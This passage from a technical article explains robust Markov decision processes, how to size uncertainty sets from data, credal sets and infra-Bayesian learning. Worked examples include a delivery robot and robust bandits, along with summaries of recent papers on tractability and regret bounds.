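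The difficulty comes from unknown transitions. If only the rewards are unknown, the planner doesn't need rectangularity, because a policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards. With a finite list of possible reward functions, a linear program finds the best stationary policy.

### Linking the actions within a state

NP-hardness applies to a family of problems as a whole, so some kinds of coupled set can still be manageable. One such kind is the s-rectangular set, which keeps the states separate but links the actions within each state, as in the example with the base.

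In the robot example, suppose that fast and careful driving share a single allowance of 0.25 instead of having one each. In the second pass, a working robot has a value of 10, so under the nominal model fast driving scores 18.55 and careful driving scores 16.64. Each 0.01 of probability that the adversary moves lowers the score of the affected action by 0.09. If the planner commits to fast driving, the adversary uses the whole allowance against it and the score drops to 16.30. If the planner tosses a fair coin, each change the adversary makes matters only half the time, and the worst-case average is 16.47. The best policy for an s-rectangular set may therefore have to randomize, which some users will find hard to accept. Grand-Clément gives medical treatment as an example where randomizing may be difficult to explain.

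Randomizing also makes each pass slower, because the planner has to solve a small game in every state instead of just comparing numbers. General-purpose optimization software can do this, but only for fairly small problems. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) presents a much faster method for sets in which the actions share a budget of this kind.

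The method breaks the game into simpler problems, one for each action. To test whether the adversary can push a state's value down to some level, it finds the smallest change to each action's probabilities that would lower that action's value to that level, adds up the changes and compares the total with the budget. Lowering the values of both of the robot's actions to 16.47 takes a change of 0.231 for fast driving and 0.019 for careful driving, which together use the whole budget of 0.25. Lowering them further would exceed the budget.

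Ho and colleagues report that their algorithms run several orders of magnitude faster than leading commercial solvers and are often slower than ordinary planning only by a logarithmic factor. An ordinary pass takes roughly S²A arithmetic operations for S states and A actions, or ten million for 1,000 states and 10 actions, so an extra logarithmic factor is still practical. When the budget is measured as a weighted sum of absolute changes, a common choice, their algorithms also run an order of magnitude faster than a 2018 algorithm.

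Other methods have different limits. Derman and colleagues showed in 2021 that a modified form of ordinary planning can solve some s-rectangular problems in almost the same time as the non-robust version. But Ho and colleagues point out that this method may consider worst cases whose "probabilities" are negative or don't sum to 1, which makes the policy more cautious than necessary. Grand-Clément and Petrik have written the problem as a single convex optimization, which might eventually lead to a stronger guarantee on running time, but the formula contains exponentially large numbers and isn't practical yet.

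### Linking different states

Mannor and colleagues (2016) proposed k-rectangular sets for cases where bad luck is limited overall. The best-known example is the "lightning does not strike twice" model, in which the adversary can depart from the nominal model only a fixed number of times. In the nominal model, the robot survives ten fast trips with probability 0.60. That probability falls to 0.03 if the adversary can raise the chance of breaking to 0.30 on every trip, but only to 0.33 if it can do so on just two.

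We can plan with such a set by adding to each state a count of the departures so far. The robust Bellman equation then works on the larger problem, which has one copy of the original states for each possible count. More generally, a set is k-rectangular if, whatever has happened in the states already visited, at most k different sets of possibilities can remain for the other states. The larger problem then has at most k times as many states as the original.

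The planner has to know which transition probabilities the adversary has used, which Grand-Clément identifies as a serious limitation. A real robot sees only whether it broke down, and can't tell whether the chance of that was 0.05 or 0.30, so it can't keep the count. Some sets also need a very large k, and the general method assumes a fixed number of steps with no state visited twice.

An r-rectangular set, also called a factor model, better represents one physical cause behind many transitions. It has r unknown distributions over next states, called factors, and the transition probabilities for every state and action are a known mixture of them. A change in one factor then affects every state that depends on it.

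How hard a factor model is to solve depends on whether the reward for an action depends on the next state. If it doesn't, the adversary's best choice for each factor is to favor next states with low values. This choice is the same wherever the factor appears, so the adversary would gain nothing by choosing again in every state. A planner can therefore get the exact answer from the (s, a)-rectangular equation, but the links between states don't raise its guarantee. If rewards do depend on the next state, computing a fixed policy's worst-case value is NP-hard even with a single factor. In ordinary planning, we could replace each reward with its average over the next states, but here that average depends on the unknown probabilities.

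More recently, Kumar and colleagues tried to link the states by using ball-shaped sets. One overall limit covers the errors for every state and action, so a large error in one place leaves less room for errors elsewhere. An earlier proof that the problem is hard for general sets uses shapes built from many separate linear constraints, and Kumar and colleagues argue that it doesn't apply to a set with a single limit. They also show that the ball is a union of infinitely many (s, a)-rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing the limit among the states and actions. Each rectangular set is easy to handle, but finding the worst division is still difficult.

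They develop algorithms for scoring a fixed policy on such sets and report that these clearly outperform brute-force search. They call the problem "potentially tractable", which is weaker than a proof that a fast algorithm exists. The problem might still be proved hard by a different argument, and even with a way to score each policy, a planner would still have to search for the best one.

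## How large the set of models should be

In the delivery robot example, the adversary could raise the chance of a breakdown by 0.25 for fast driving but only 0.01 for careful driving. Those two numbers, which were assumed for the example, determined how the robot drove. A real planner has to estimate them from data. If the set of models is too small, it may leave out the true world, and if it is too large, the guarantee may be too low to be useful.

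Most of the theory on this question comes from distributionally robust optimization (DRO), the study of decisions that do best under the worst probability distribution in a set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) surveys the field. A basic DRO problem has one decision and one random outcome. A robust planner with a separate set for each state and action solves a small problem of this kind each time it computes the inner minimum of the robust Bellman equation.

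### Balls of distributions

Early work on distributionally robust optimization (DRO) used sets containing every distribution with a given mean and variance. Very different distributions can share both, so these sets don't shrink to the true distribution even with unlimited data. Newer work often starts from the empirical distribution, which gives each outcome a probability equal to its frequency in the data, and includes every distribution within some distance of it. The radius of this ball limits how far the planner's worst case can be from the empirical distribution. Which distributions the ball excludes also depends on how the designer measures distance.

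Suppose the robot has made 100 trips without a breakdown.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A total variation ball with a radius of 0.05 lets the adversary raise the chance of a breakdown from 0 to 0.05. The adversary could instead move that 0.05 to any other outcome in the model, however far-fetched, so if outcomes can be arbitrarily bad, the worst case can be too.

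The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution P from the empirical distribution P̂ is

KL(P, P̂) = Σ P(z) · ln( P(z) / P̂(z) ), summing over outcomes z

The KL divergence is infinite if P allows an outcome that never occurred in the data, so a KL ball of any radius around the robot's record contains no distribution in which the robot breaks down. Designers can avoid this by starting from a nominal model that gives every outcome some probability, or by swapping P and P̂ in the formula. The swapped version keeps the distributions under which the observed data would have been reasonably likely. With a radius of 0.03, it allows a breakdown chance of up to about 3 percent per trip. At that rate, the robot would still complete 100 trips in a row without a breakdown 5 percent of the time.

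The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least work needed to reshape one into the other, as if they were piles of sand, where work is the amount moved times the distance it moves. If the outcome is a delivery time, a radius of one minute allows every delivery to be a minute later than predicted, or one in a hundred to be 100 minutes later. A Wasserstein ball can therefore include distributions with outcomes that were never observed, but it leaves out those in which remote outcomes are common. Its usefulness also depends on a sensible measure of distance between outcomes. Physical distance, for example, puts a robot one centimeter from the top of a staircase very close to one that has just gone over the edge, even though the consequences are very different.

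None of these balls can include an outcome that the designers left out of the model altogether.

### The percentile guarantee

The data are random, so a ball built from them will sometimes miss the truth. Let U be the set built from the data, π* the worst-case policy for it and v* the promised value. Whenever U contains the true world P₀, the earlier one-line proof shows that π* delivers at least v*. The promise therefore holds at least as often as the set contains the truth:

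Pr[ R(π*, P₀) ≥ v* ] ≥ Pr[ P₀ in U ]

If a method builds sets of models that contain the true model 95 percent of the time, then at least 95 percent of the time a policy's true return will be no lower than its worst-case return over the set. Grand-Clément gives this result, the percentile guarantee, as an exercise. The 95 percent describes how often the method succeeds over many random data sets, not the probability that one particular set of models contains the true one.

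Kuhn and colleagues give a stronger version for DRO, in which the bound holds for every decision at once. If the set contains the true distribution, all the bounds are valid, so the optimizer's curse can't undermine them as it does separate bounds for each option. *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) proves a similar result for planning problems that can have continuous states. With a suitable radius, the guarantee holds with the chosen probability for all starting states at once.

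### How much data a small radius takes

The L1 distance adds up the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities. It is twice the total variation distance, so its maximum is 2. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, use a standard bound on this distance to set the radius for each state s and action a:

ψ(s, a) = √( (2 / n(s, a)) · ln( S · A · 2^S / δ ) )

Here n(s, a) is the number of times action a appears in state s in the data, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the permitted probability that at least one ball fails to contain the true next-state distribution. The factor 2^S counts the possible sets of next states, since the estimated probability of any of these sets could be wrong. The factor S · A accounts for the requirement that all the balls contain their true distributions at the same time.

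For a single state and action with 10 possible next states and 95 percent confidence, the logarithm is ln(1,024/0.05) = 9.93. The radius is then √(2 · 9.93/100) = 0.45 after 100 samples and 0.045 after 10,000, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as much data.

To see how such a radius affects a plan, suppose nine of ten states earn 1 per step and the tenth is a trap that earns nothing and has no exit. The agent has only one action. It has never fallen into the trap, and γ is 0.9, so the nominal model predicts a value of 10. At every step, the adversary can send the agent into the trap with a probability of half the radius.

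| Samples per state | Radius, one state alone | Radius, all ten states at once | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 5.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.045 | 0.049 | 8.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0045 | 0.0049 | 9.8 |

Covering all ten states at once takes few extra samples, because S · A appears inside a logarithm. Increasing the number of next states takes many more. With 1,000 next states instead of 10, a single state and action would need about 7,000 samples for a radius of 0.45. There are also more states to sample, so the whole data set has to grow roughly with the square of the number of states.

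The amount of data needed to shrink a Wasserstein ball depends on d, the number of dimensions of the uncertain outcome. Kuhn and colleagues report that when d is more than 2, halving the radius takes 2^d times as much data, and that no method of analysis can improve much on this rate. Halving the radius therefore takes 8 times as much data in three dimensions and 1,024 times as much in ten. In *Structured ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization*, Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos (2023) reduce the data needed for outcomes made of independent parts by building a smaller set from the parts. If a ten-dimensional disturbance consists of two independent five-dimensional ones, halving the radius for each part takes only 32 times as much data. If the parts are not independent, the smaller set may not contain the true distribution.

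*Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) gives the number of samples needed to solve the robust problem for a given uncertainty set. The planner can draw samples from several unknown transition models, and the set contains only mixtures of them. Finding a policy within ε of the best worst-case value takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about four times as many. The result doesn't establish how large the set should be, and the true world could still lie outside the mixtures.

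### Smaller sets with the same promise

The L1 bound makes no assumptions about the true probabilities, which is one reason it is so loose. A Bayesian approach can often give a smaller set. Petrik and Russell sample many possible transition distributions from the posterior and find the smallest ball around their average that leaves out only a fraction δ/(S · A) of them. Such a ball is called a credible region. Unlike the 95 percent confidence level of an L1 bound, a 95 percent credible level means that, given these data and if the prior is right, there is a 95 percent chance that the true world is in the set.

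Petrik and Russell argue that even a credible region is larger than necessary, because it protects every policy the planner might have chosen. The guarantee needs only the weaker form of coverage, for the one policy the planner chooses, which a much smaller set can provide.

One of their examples has three possible next states, which occurred 3, 2 and 5 times in ten samples. Suppose only the third state has any value, so only its probability matters. At 90 percent confidence, the L1 ball has a radius of 0.94 and allows this probability to be as low as 0.03. With a uniform prior, the posterior gives a 90 percent chance that the probability is above 0.29. A set that allows it to be as low as 0.29 is therefore large enough in this case, but might be too small if the second state were the valuable one.

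The set has to be chosen before the values of the states are known, because those values come from solving the problem with that set. Petrik and Russell's algorithm, RSVF, starts with a set that is large enough for its current estimate of the values, solves the robust problem, and checks whether the set is also large enough for the values that result. If not, it enlarges the set to work for those values as well and tries again. The loop may never finish, in which case the planner can fall back on credible regions.

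They tested the methods on simulated data with known true probabilities. The simplest test had one state, one action and five next states with fixed values, and used 200 data sets of each size. RSVF gave tighter guarantees than credible regions, which gave tighter guarantees than L1 balls. The methods were designed to let 5 percent of guarantees fail. None failed with L1 balls or credible regions, and about 5 percent failed with RSVF. Planning with the average model came closest to the true value but gave no meaningful protection.

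RSVF again gave the tightest guarantees of the robust methods on two complete planning problems, the standard RiverSwim test and a model of controlling a growing population. None of the methods' guarantees failed, so even RSVF was more conservative than it had to be.

These results show only how tight the guarantees were, not how much reward the policies earned, because the score was the gap between the guaranteed value and the best achievable value. The one-state tests also favored the Bayesian methods, since the true probabilities came from the same prior those methods used. A further concern is that RSVF relies on the extreme tail of the posterior. In the population model, which has 20 states and two actions, RSVF's cutoff depends on the lowest one to three of 1,000 samples.

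Kuhn and colleagues describe a similar reduction that Lam proved in 2019 for DRO. With plenty of data, a ball based on the swapped KL divergence can give a valid interval for the best achievable value even if it is too small to contain the whole true distribution. For ten outcomes, its radius can be less than a quarter of the radius needed for full coverage. But this result holds only in the limit of large samples and under regularity conditions, and a planner is most likely to exploit its model where it has few samples.

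### Choosing a radius by its cost

No mathematical result makes 95 percent the right level of confidence. Some methods instead choose the radius by considering how much each increase in protection reduces performance.

One approach trades the average reward against its variance. The chi-square divergence is another measure of distance between distributions, and Kuhn and colleagues prove a formula for it which implies that, within a chi-square ball of radius r, the expected reward can fall below its empirical average by at most

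√( r · variance of the reward )

When the radius r is small enough, the worst case usually equals this bound, and r sets how heavily the planner penalizes variability. If decisions can vary continuously, a small change from the decision with the highest average barely lowers the average but can noticeably reduce the spread. Suppose a change of size x lowers the average by x² and the standard deviation by 2x. A change of 0.1 then lowers the average by 0.01 and the standard deviation by 0.2, while a change of 1 lowers them by 1 and 2. A designer can therefore raise the radius until the average starts to fall faster than the extra stability is worth.

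A penalty based on the variance of observed rewards works well for ordinary variability but poorly against model exploitation. If a robot has driven fast three times and earned the same reward each time, the variance is zero and so is the penalty. The usual chi-square ball around the data, like a KL ball, contains only distributions over outcomes that have already occurred.

In cross-validation, the designer plans with several radii, estimates how well each resulting policy would do on data held back from planning, and keeps the radius whose policy scores best. This may give good average results, but it doesn't ensure any particular level of coverage. The held-back data also come from the same source as the rest, so they have the same gaps and mistakes, such as the mislabeled positions in the Wall data. If the logs contain only a few cautious actions, the designer can't tell from them how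 a bolder policy would have done.

*Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control* (2025) makes the trade-off explicit for one-off decisions, using sets of possible outcomes instead of sets of models. For each set size, it estimates an upper bound on how often the real outcome will fall outside the set and another on the regret, which is how much worse the robust decision does than one made with knowledge of the outcome. The designer can then see, for example, how much the bound on regret would rise if the bound on outcomes outside the set were halved.

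### Wide where data are thin

Using the same radius for every state and action gives little protection against model exploitation. Suppose the adversary can raise the chance of a breakdown by 0.25 for both of the robot's actions. Fast driving then has a worst-case value of 27.0 and careful driving 22.2, so the robust planner drives fast, just as the nominal planner does. A larger shared radius lowers both values, but no shared radius reverses their order, so the planner always chooses fast driving even though the robot has hardly any experience of it.

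In the earlier example, the planner switched to careful driving because fast driving had a larger allowance. The L1 formula produces such a difference automatically, since the radius depends on the visit count n(s, a). With two possible next states and 95 percent confidence for each action separately, an allowance of 0.25 corresponds to about 35 fast trips, and an allowance of 0.01 to about 22,000 careful trips.

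With 10 possible next states and four samples or fewer, the formula gives a radius above 2, so the set contains every possible distribution. The planner must then assume that the action leads straight to the worst state in the model. This prevents model error from making an untried action look good, but it also prevents the action from looking good when the model correctly predicts a good outcome.

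When Petrik and Russell tested L1 balls, they made them less conservative by treating any transition missing from the data as impossible. That is reasonable if each action has only a few possible results, but it removes protection against failures that haven't happened yet. Sizing the set by counting samples also stops working when states are camera images, because the same image almost never appears twice. Planners then need another estimate of where the model is unreliable, often from neural networks.

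### Failures that the data don't contain

Cohen and Hutter (2020) object to this whole approach in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. They argue that robust planning assumes the agent knows the transition probabilities to within some fixed tolerance everywhere. To learn them that well, the agent would have to explore everywhere, including every failure state that the robust policy is supposed to avoid.

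The objection is decisive against a small radius that applies everywhere. It is weaker against a radius that varies, because the agent can leave dangerous actions untried and keep their sets wide. But a wide set doesn't show which untried actions are dangerous, so the planner treats a harmless shortcut and a jump off a bridge alike if it has tried neither. To tell them apart without trying them, it needs another source of knowledge, such as a prior, a physical theory or a human adviser. Cohen and Hutter's agent uses a set of the theories with the highest posterior probability, and can ask a mentor to act in its place.

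In a changing world, an action that was safe before may not be safe now. The radius formulas assume that the data come from the same world in which the agent will act. Suppose that the robot breaks down on 4 percent of careful trips in summer and 15 percent in winter. After 100 summer trips with four breakdowns, the L1 ball allows a breakdown chance of up to 19 percent, which happens to include the winter rate. After 10,000 summer trips with the same breakdown rate, the limit is 5.5 percent. The additional data make the set a better description of summer, but the set no longer includes the winter rate, so the robot is not protected in winter.

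Designers can allow for change by adding a margin that doesn't shrink as data accumulate. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) does this by assuming that a fraction ε of future outcomes may come from an arbitrary distribution. With no limit on how bad those outcomes could be, the worst case might be infinitely bad, so the method first uses data to find a region that contains most of the probability. The worst-case value is then (1 − ε) times the average within the region, plus ε times the worst outcome in it. If the average is 8, the worst outcome is −20 and ε is 0.05, the result is 6.6.

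The method certifies, with a chosen confidence, that the region holds at least a given share of the true distribution. The certificate requires samples from that distribution and doesn't show how large ε should be. The right ε depends on how different winter will be from summer, which can't be estimated from summer data.

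## Credal sets and hypotheses that describe only part of the world

A designer who can't predict how different winter will be from summer may still know something that holds in both. For example, the designer may know that the delivery robot's chance of breaking down on a careful trip never exceeds 15 percent, without knowing the actual chance, which may change from day to day.

The distributions that fit such a statement form a credal set, which is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. "Closed" means that the set includes its own boundary, so the worst case is always a member. The lower expectation of a reward is its smallest expected value over the set K:

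lower expectation of r = min over P in K of E_P[r]

If a completed trip earns 8 and a breakdown loses 20, the lower expectation of a careful trip is 0.85 · 8 − 0.15 · 20 = 3.8.

Adding mixtures of whole worlds to a set never changes this minimum, because the expected value under a mixture lies between the values under its parts. In the earlier example, the agent knew p was either 0 or 1. A mixture of those two worlds is a world in which a single coin toss fixes p permanently, so the agent can still discover p on its first trip. Making the set convex lowered the guarantee from 4.29 to 2.37 because it instead mixed the transition probabilities at every step, which added a world where p stays at 0.5 and the agent has nothing to discover.

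### Leaving the rest to an adversary

In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision making for agents that can't satisfy realizability. An agent can only compute with hypotheses that are simpler than the real world, which contains the agent and many other complicated things.

Their solution is to let a hypothesis describe only part of the world. One of their examples is an infinite string of bits in which every other bit is 0. The hypothesis is the set of all distributions over strings with this property, and an adversary may fill in the remaining bits in any way. The true source of the string could be too complex for the agent to represent, but the hypothesis is still true as long as every other bit is 0.

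Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, shows how this can affect a decision. Omega, who is very good at predicting people, has two yes-no questions, each with a 50 percent chance that the answer is yes. Omega asks Bob, a Bayesian, one of them, and Bob may bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. Bob expects to gain 5 cents on average. But Omega knows what Bob would say to each question and picks one he would get wrong, if there is one. Bob therefore wins only if he would have been right about both, and he loses 47.5 cents per bet on average. A single distribution could capture this only if it changed with Bob's planned answers.

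Ingrid's hypothesis fixes the odds of each answer at 50 percent but doesn't specify how Omega chooses the question. The worst case of betting is then −47.5 cents, so she declines. If the questioner is choosing at random, her caution costs her 5 cents a round. She could get the 5 cents safely by tossing a coin to decide her answer, if Omega couldn't predict the toss. Kosoy and Appel don't assume that she has such a coin, because an agent's random number generator is part of the world too.

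### Why this is not fear of everything

An infra-Bayesian agent has many hypotheses, usually with a prior probability for each, and assumes the worst only about what each hypothesis leaves open, so it doesn't have to guard against every conceivable disaster. For example, under the hypothesis that a bridge fails on at most one crossing in a million, the adversary can't collapse the bridge more often than that. An agent that has learned this hypothesis can cross, even if it knows nothing about the traffic on the other side.

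The prior also deals with an earlier problem. In the example with Actions A and B, a fourth model that gave −100 for every option made all the worst cases equal, so the planner had no reason to prefer one option. Suppose instead that the fourth model is a separate hypothesis with a weight of 0.05, and that a hypothesis with a weight of 0.95 covers the first three models. The agent takes the worst case within each hypothesis and then averages:

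- Action A: 0.95 · 5 − 0.05 · 100 = −0.25
- Action B: 0.95 · (−20) − 0.05 · 100 = −24
- Do nothing: 0.95 · 0 − 0.05 · 100 = −5

The unavoidable disaster lowers every score by the same 5 points, so it no longer affects the choice. Someone still has to decide which possibilities share a hypothesis and which get separate weights, and in this example that decision determines the choice.

### Keeping count of the branch that didn't happen

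An agent can abandon a good plan if it updates a set of distributions in the obvious way, by updating each one separately after an observation. Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate the problem with an agent that sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". The agent is in one of two environments, with no probabilities assigned to them. In COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

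When the coin lands tails, the agent should say "tails", which helps in COPY and makes no difference in REVERSE HEADS. That leaves the question of what to say after heads. Before the toss, the two plans have these expected values:

| What to say after heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | ½ · 1 + ½ · 1 = 1 | ½ · 0 + ½ · 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | ½ · 0 + ½ · 1 = 0.5 | ½ · 1 + ½ · 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

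The agent plans to say "tails", and the coin lands heads. If it now updates each environment separately, "heads" earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0 for either answer, so the agent has no reason to stick to its plan, and saying "heads" would halve its original guarantee.

Separate updating drops the second half of each sum in the table, the reward from the branch where the coin lands tails. The infra-Bayesian update keeps it. Each environment carries a weight, which starts at 1, and an offset, which starts at 0. After an observation,

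new weight = old weight × probability of the observation

new offset = old offset + old weight × expected reward from the branches now ruled out

where a branch's expected reward includes the chance of reaching it. After heads, COPY has a weight of 0.5 and an offset of 0.5, and REVERSE HEADS has a weight of 0.5 and an offset of 0.25. An action's score in each environment is the weight times the reward it would now earn, plus the offset. This gives exactly the numbers in the table, so the agent still prefers "tails". A last step rescales all the scores in the same way, without changing their order.

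*Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (adamShimi, 2021) explains that the weights also record how well each environment predicted the observation. If one environment gave the observation a probability of 50 percent and another gave it 1 percent, updating each separately would lose the information that the first predicted it far better. With weights of 0.5 and 0.01, the agent's next action can change the first environment's score fifty times as much as the second's.

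The offset also fixes the umbrella seller's plan. On reaching the second town, the agent adds what it would have earned from its stall in the first, so it still sells umbrellas half of the time and keeps its guarantee of ¼. But the agent must know how much it would have earned in situations that never arose, and adamShimi notes that the update doesn't solve the problem of computing this. Gilboa and Schmeidler had published an equivalent rule in 1993, so the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism is its combination with a theory of learning.

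### Robust bandits

Most of that theory so far concerns bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and each round starts afresh. Kosoy (2025), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced a version with credal sets, now known as robust bandits. The learner knows a class of hypotheses, each of which assigns a credal set of outcomes to every arm. One hypothesis, h*, is true, but the learner doesn't know which. In each of T rounds:

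1. The learner picks an arm x.
2. The adversary picks any distribution in the set h*(x), possibly in response to everything that has happened so far.
3. The learner sees an outcome y from that distribution and earns r(x, y).

Let V* be the best lower expectation that any arm has under h*. The learner's regret is

regret = T · V* − expected total reward

Regret here compares the learner with someone who knew the true hypothesis but not what the adversary would do. This standard is lenient, and regret can be negative if the adversary does less harm than it could.

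One of Kosoy's examples is a city that sets its traffic lights each day. Residents drive either to the beach or to the cinema, and both roads cross a third road with its own traffic. The average number of leisure trips and the average traffic on the third road are constant but unknown. The hypothesis doesn't specify how the leisure trips divide between beach and cinema, which depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves. In the worst case, everyone takes the road with the longer wait, so the best guarantee comes from setting the lights the same way at both intersections. The learner only has to find out how much green time the third road should get, which depends on the two averages, and doesn't have to predict who will go to the beach.

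Ordinary bandit theory doesn't cover this case. The standard stochastic version assumes each arm has a fixed reward distribution, and the standard adversarial version assumes either a limited number of arms or rewards that depend on the arm in a regular way. But if everyone goes to the beach every day, a learner with low regret in Kosoy's sense may never take advantage of it.

Kosoy proves that, for hypotheses that are linear constraints on the average outcome, regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. With a hundred times as many rounds, the bound on total regret is about ten times as large, and the bound on regret per round is about a tenth as large. The bound also grows with the square of the number of unknown parameters. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) reduces this to linear growth, so ten parameters contribute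 a factor of 10 instead of 100.

Their framework allows several hypotheses to be true at once. If the robot's chance of a breakdown is never above 5 percent, it is also never above 15 percent. A learner with low regret on every hypothesis in the class will earn, on average, at least about as much as the most favorable true hypothesis guarantees. If the 5 percent limit fails in winter but the 15 percent limit holds all year, the bound based on the 15 percent limit still applies, as long as someone repairs the robot after each breakdown.

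Appel and Kosoy also cover reinforcement learning in episodes, where actions do affect later states until the episode ends. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T episodes, their bound is proportional to H√(S³AT), compared with H²(SAT²)^⅓ in earlier work by Tian and colleagues. The new bound is smaller when T is large enough, which takes about 400 million episodes with 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. Their algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

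### One fast case and its neighbors

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the first robust-bandit learner for an infinite set of arms that is both fast and accurate. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem and the number of rounds T, and its regret grows as √T up to logarithmic factors. It works when the arms and the outcomes each form a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the arm to the average outcome.

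In a simpler version of the algorithm, the learner keeps a region of arm-outcome pairs that its experience supports. It picks the arm with the best worst case within this region, plays it n times and averages the outcomes. If the average falls outside the region, the learner enlarges the region to include it. This can happen only about log n times. Otherwise the arm has done about as well as expected, with an error of roughly 1/√n per round. The learner does not need to identify the whole hypothesis, because outcomes that the adversary never produces do no harm.

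Up to logarithms, regret is then about n + T/√n. For a million rounds, the best n is 10,000, which makes each term 10,000. The final algorithm cuts a block short as soon as the outcomes look wrong, which reduces regret to around 1,000. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found this improvement, working from the researchers' notes.

The solution set of the equations must also cross the ball of outcomes at a clear angle. In a disc of radius 1, a line 0.99 from the center has a segment of length 0.28 inside the disc, while a line at distance 1 only touches it. A tiny error in the line's position can therefore greatly change which outcomes are possible, and the regret bound grows without limit as the line approaches the edge of the disc.

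Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard. Kosoy and Pathak prove this for three of them:

- The outcomes form a simplex, the natural shape for probabilities over a finite list of outcomes, instead of a ball.
- The arms form a general polytope, a shape with flat faces.
- The constraints depend on the arm, the outcome and the hypothesis in a slightly more complicated way.

In all three cases, finding the best arm is hard even for someone who already knows the true hypothesis. In another constructed problem, finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard. These results make a general fast method unlikely, though problems with few possible outcomes may still be manageable.

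### Pessimistic within a hypothesis, optimistic between them

A robust-bandit learner assumes the worst about whatever a hypothesis leaves open, but it doesn't assume that the worst hypothesis is true. Kosoy's algorithm keeps every hypothesis that the data haven't ruled out, picks the one with the highest guaranteed value and plays its best arm. If that hypothesis is wrong, the outcomes will eventually rule it out. The simpler algorithm by Kosoy and Pathak even seeks out arms for which its region contains no possible outcome. By contrast, a planner with a wide uncertainty set around every untried action avoids those actions.

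Optimism is a good way to learn when the agent can recover from its mistakes. In a bandit, a bad choice affects only one round, and in episodic learning the damage ends with the episode. The original delivery robot, however, can never recover from a breakdown. If its class includes the hypothesis that fast trips are harmless, an optimistic learner will drive fast until it breaks down, when it can no longer use what it has learned. The √T bounds therefore give no assurance where a single mistake is irreversible. An agent in that position needs to learn about danger from someone else, as Cohen and Hutter's agent does from its mentor.

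### A first working agent

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept agent of this kind. It stores a finite list of weighted distributions with offsets, updates them as described above and picks the policy whose worst-case outcome is best. When the list had only one item, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four ordinary two-armed bandits.

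In another test, the first arm gave a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities could change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees a probability of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents it was compared with were each certain of one extreme case, and some chose the first arm. A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would have chosen the second arm too. The infra-Bayesian agent would keep choosing the second arm even if the first kept giving more reward, because its only hypothesis allows the probabilities to change at any step.

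In the most informative test, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm is a trap because it also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The Bayesian agents started with a prior probability of being in a risky world, while the infra-Bayesian agent had none. Regret here means the shortfall from the best policy for the true world.

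| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th-percentile regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The Bayesian agents in the table always took the action that looked best. Other Bayesian agents used Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random from the posterior and acts on it. With the wrong prior, the Thompson-sampling agents did about as badly as those in the table, with a catastrophe rate of 64.5 percent and a median regret of 595.2. With the right prior in the mostly risky worlds, their catastrophe rate was 7.5 percent and their median regret was 28.8. Both were worse than the infra-Bayesian agent's, but their 95th-percentile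 regret was slightly lower, at 124.8.

The regret figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds in which the trapped arm has a 1 percent chance of catastrophe per pull. If so, the better-paying arm gains 0.4 per round in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one, so a Bayesian agent that knows which arm it is should avoid it when the chance of a risky world is above 4 percent. Of the Bayesian agents that always took the best-looking action, only the one whose prior was badly wrong and on the wrong side of this threshold did worse than the infra-Bayesian agent. The infra-Bayesian agent did no better than those with the right prior, but it didn't need to be told how common risky worlds were.

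In the mostly safe worlds, a median regret of 39.6 means that the agent chose the worse arm in 99 of 100 rounds. It had identified the better arm and then avoided it. By the standard of robust bandits, this behavior has almost no regret, because the agent's set of worlds guarantees a reward of only about 0.3 per round.

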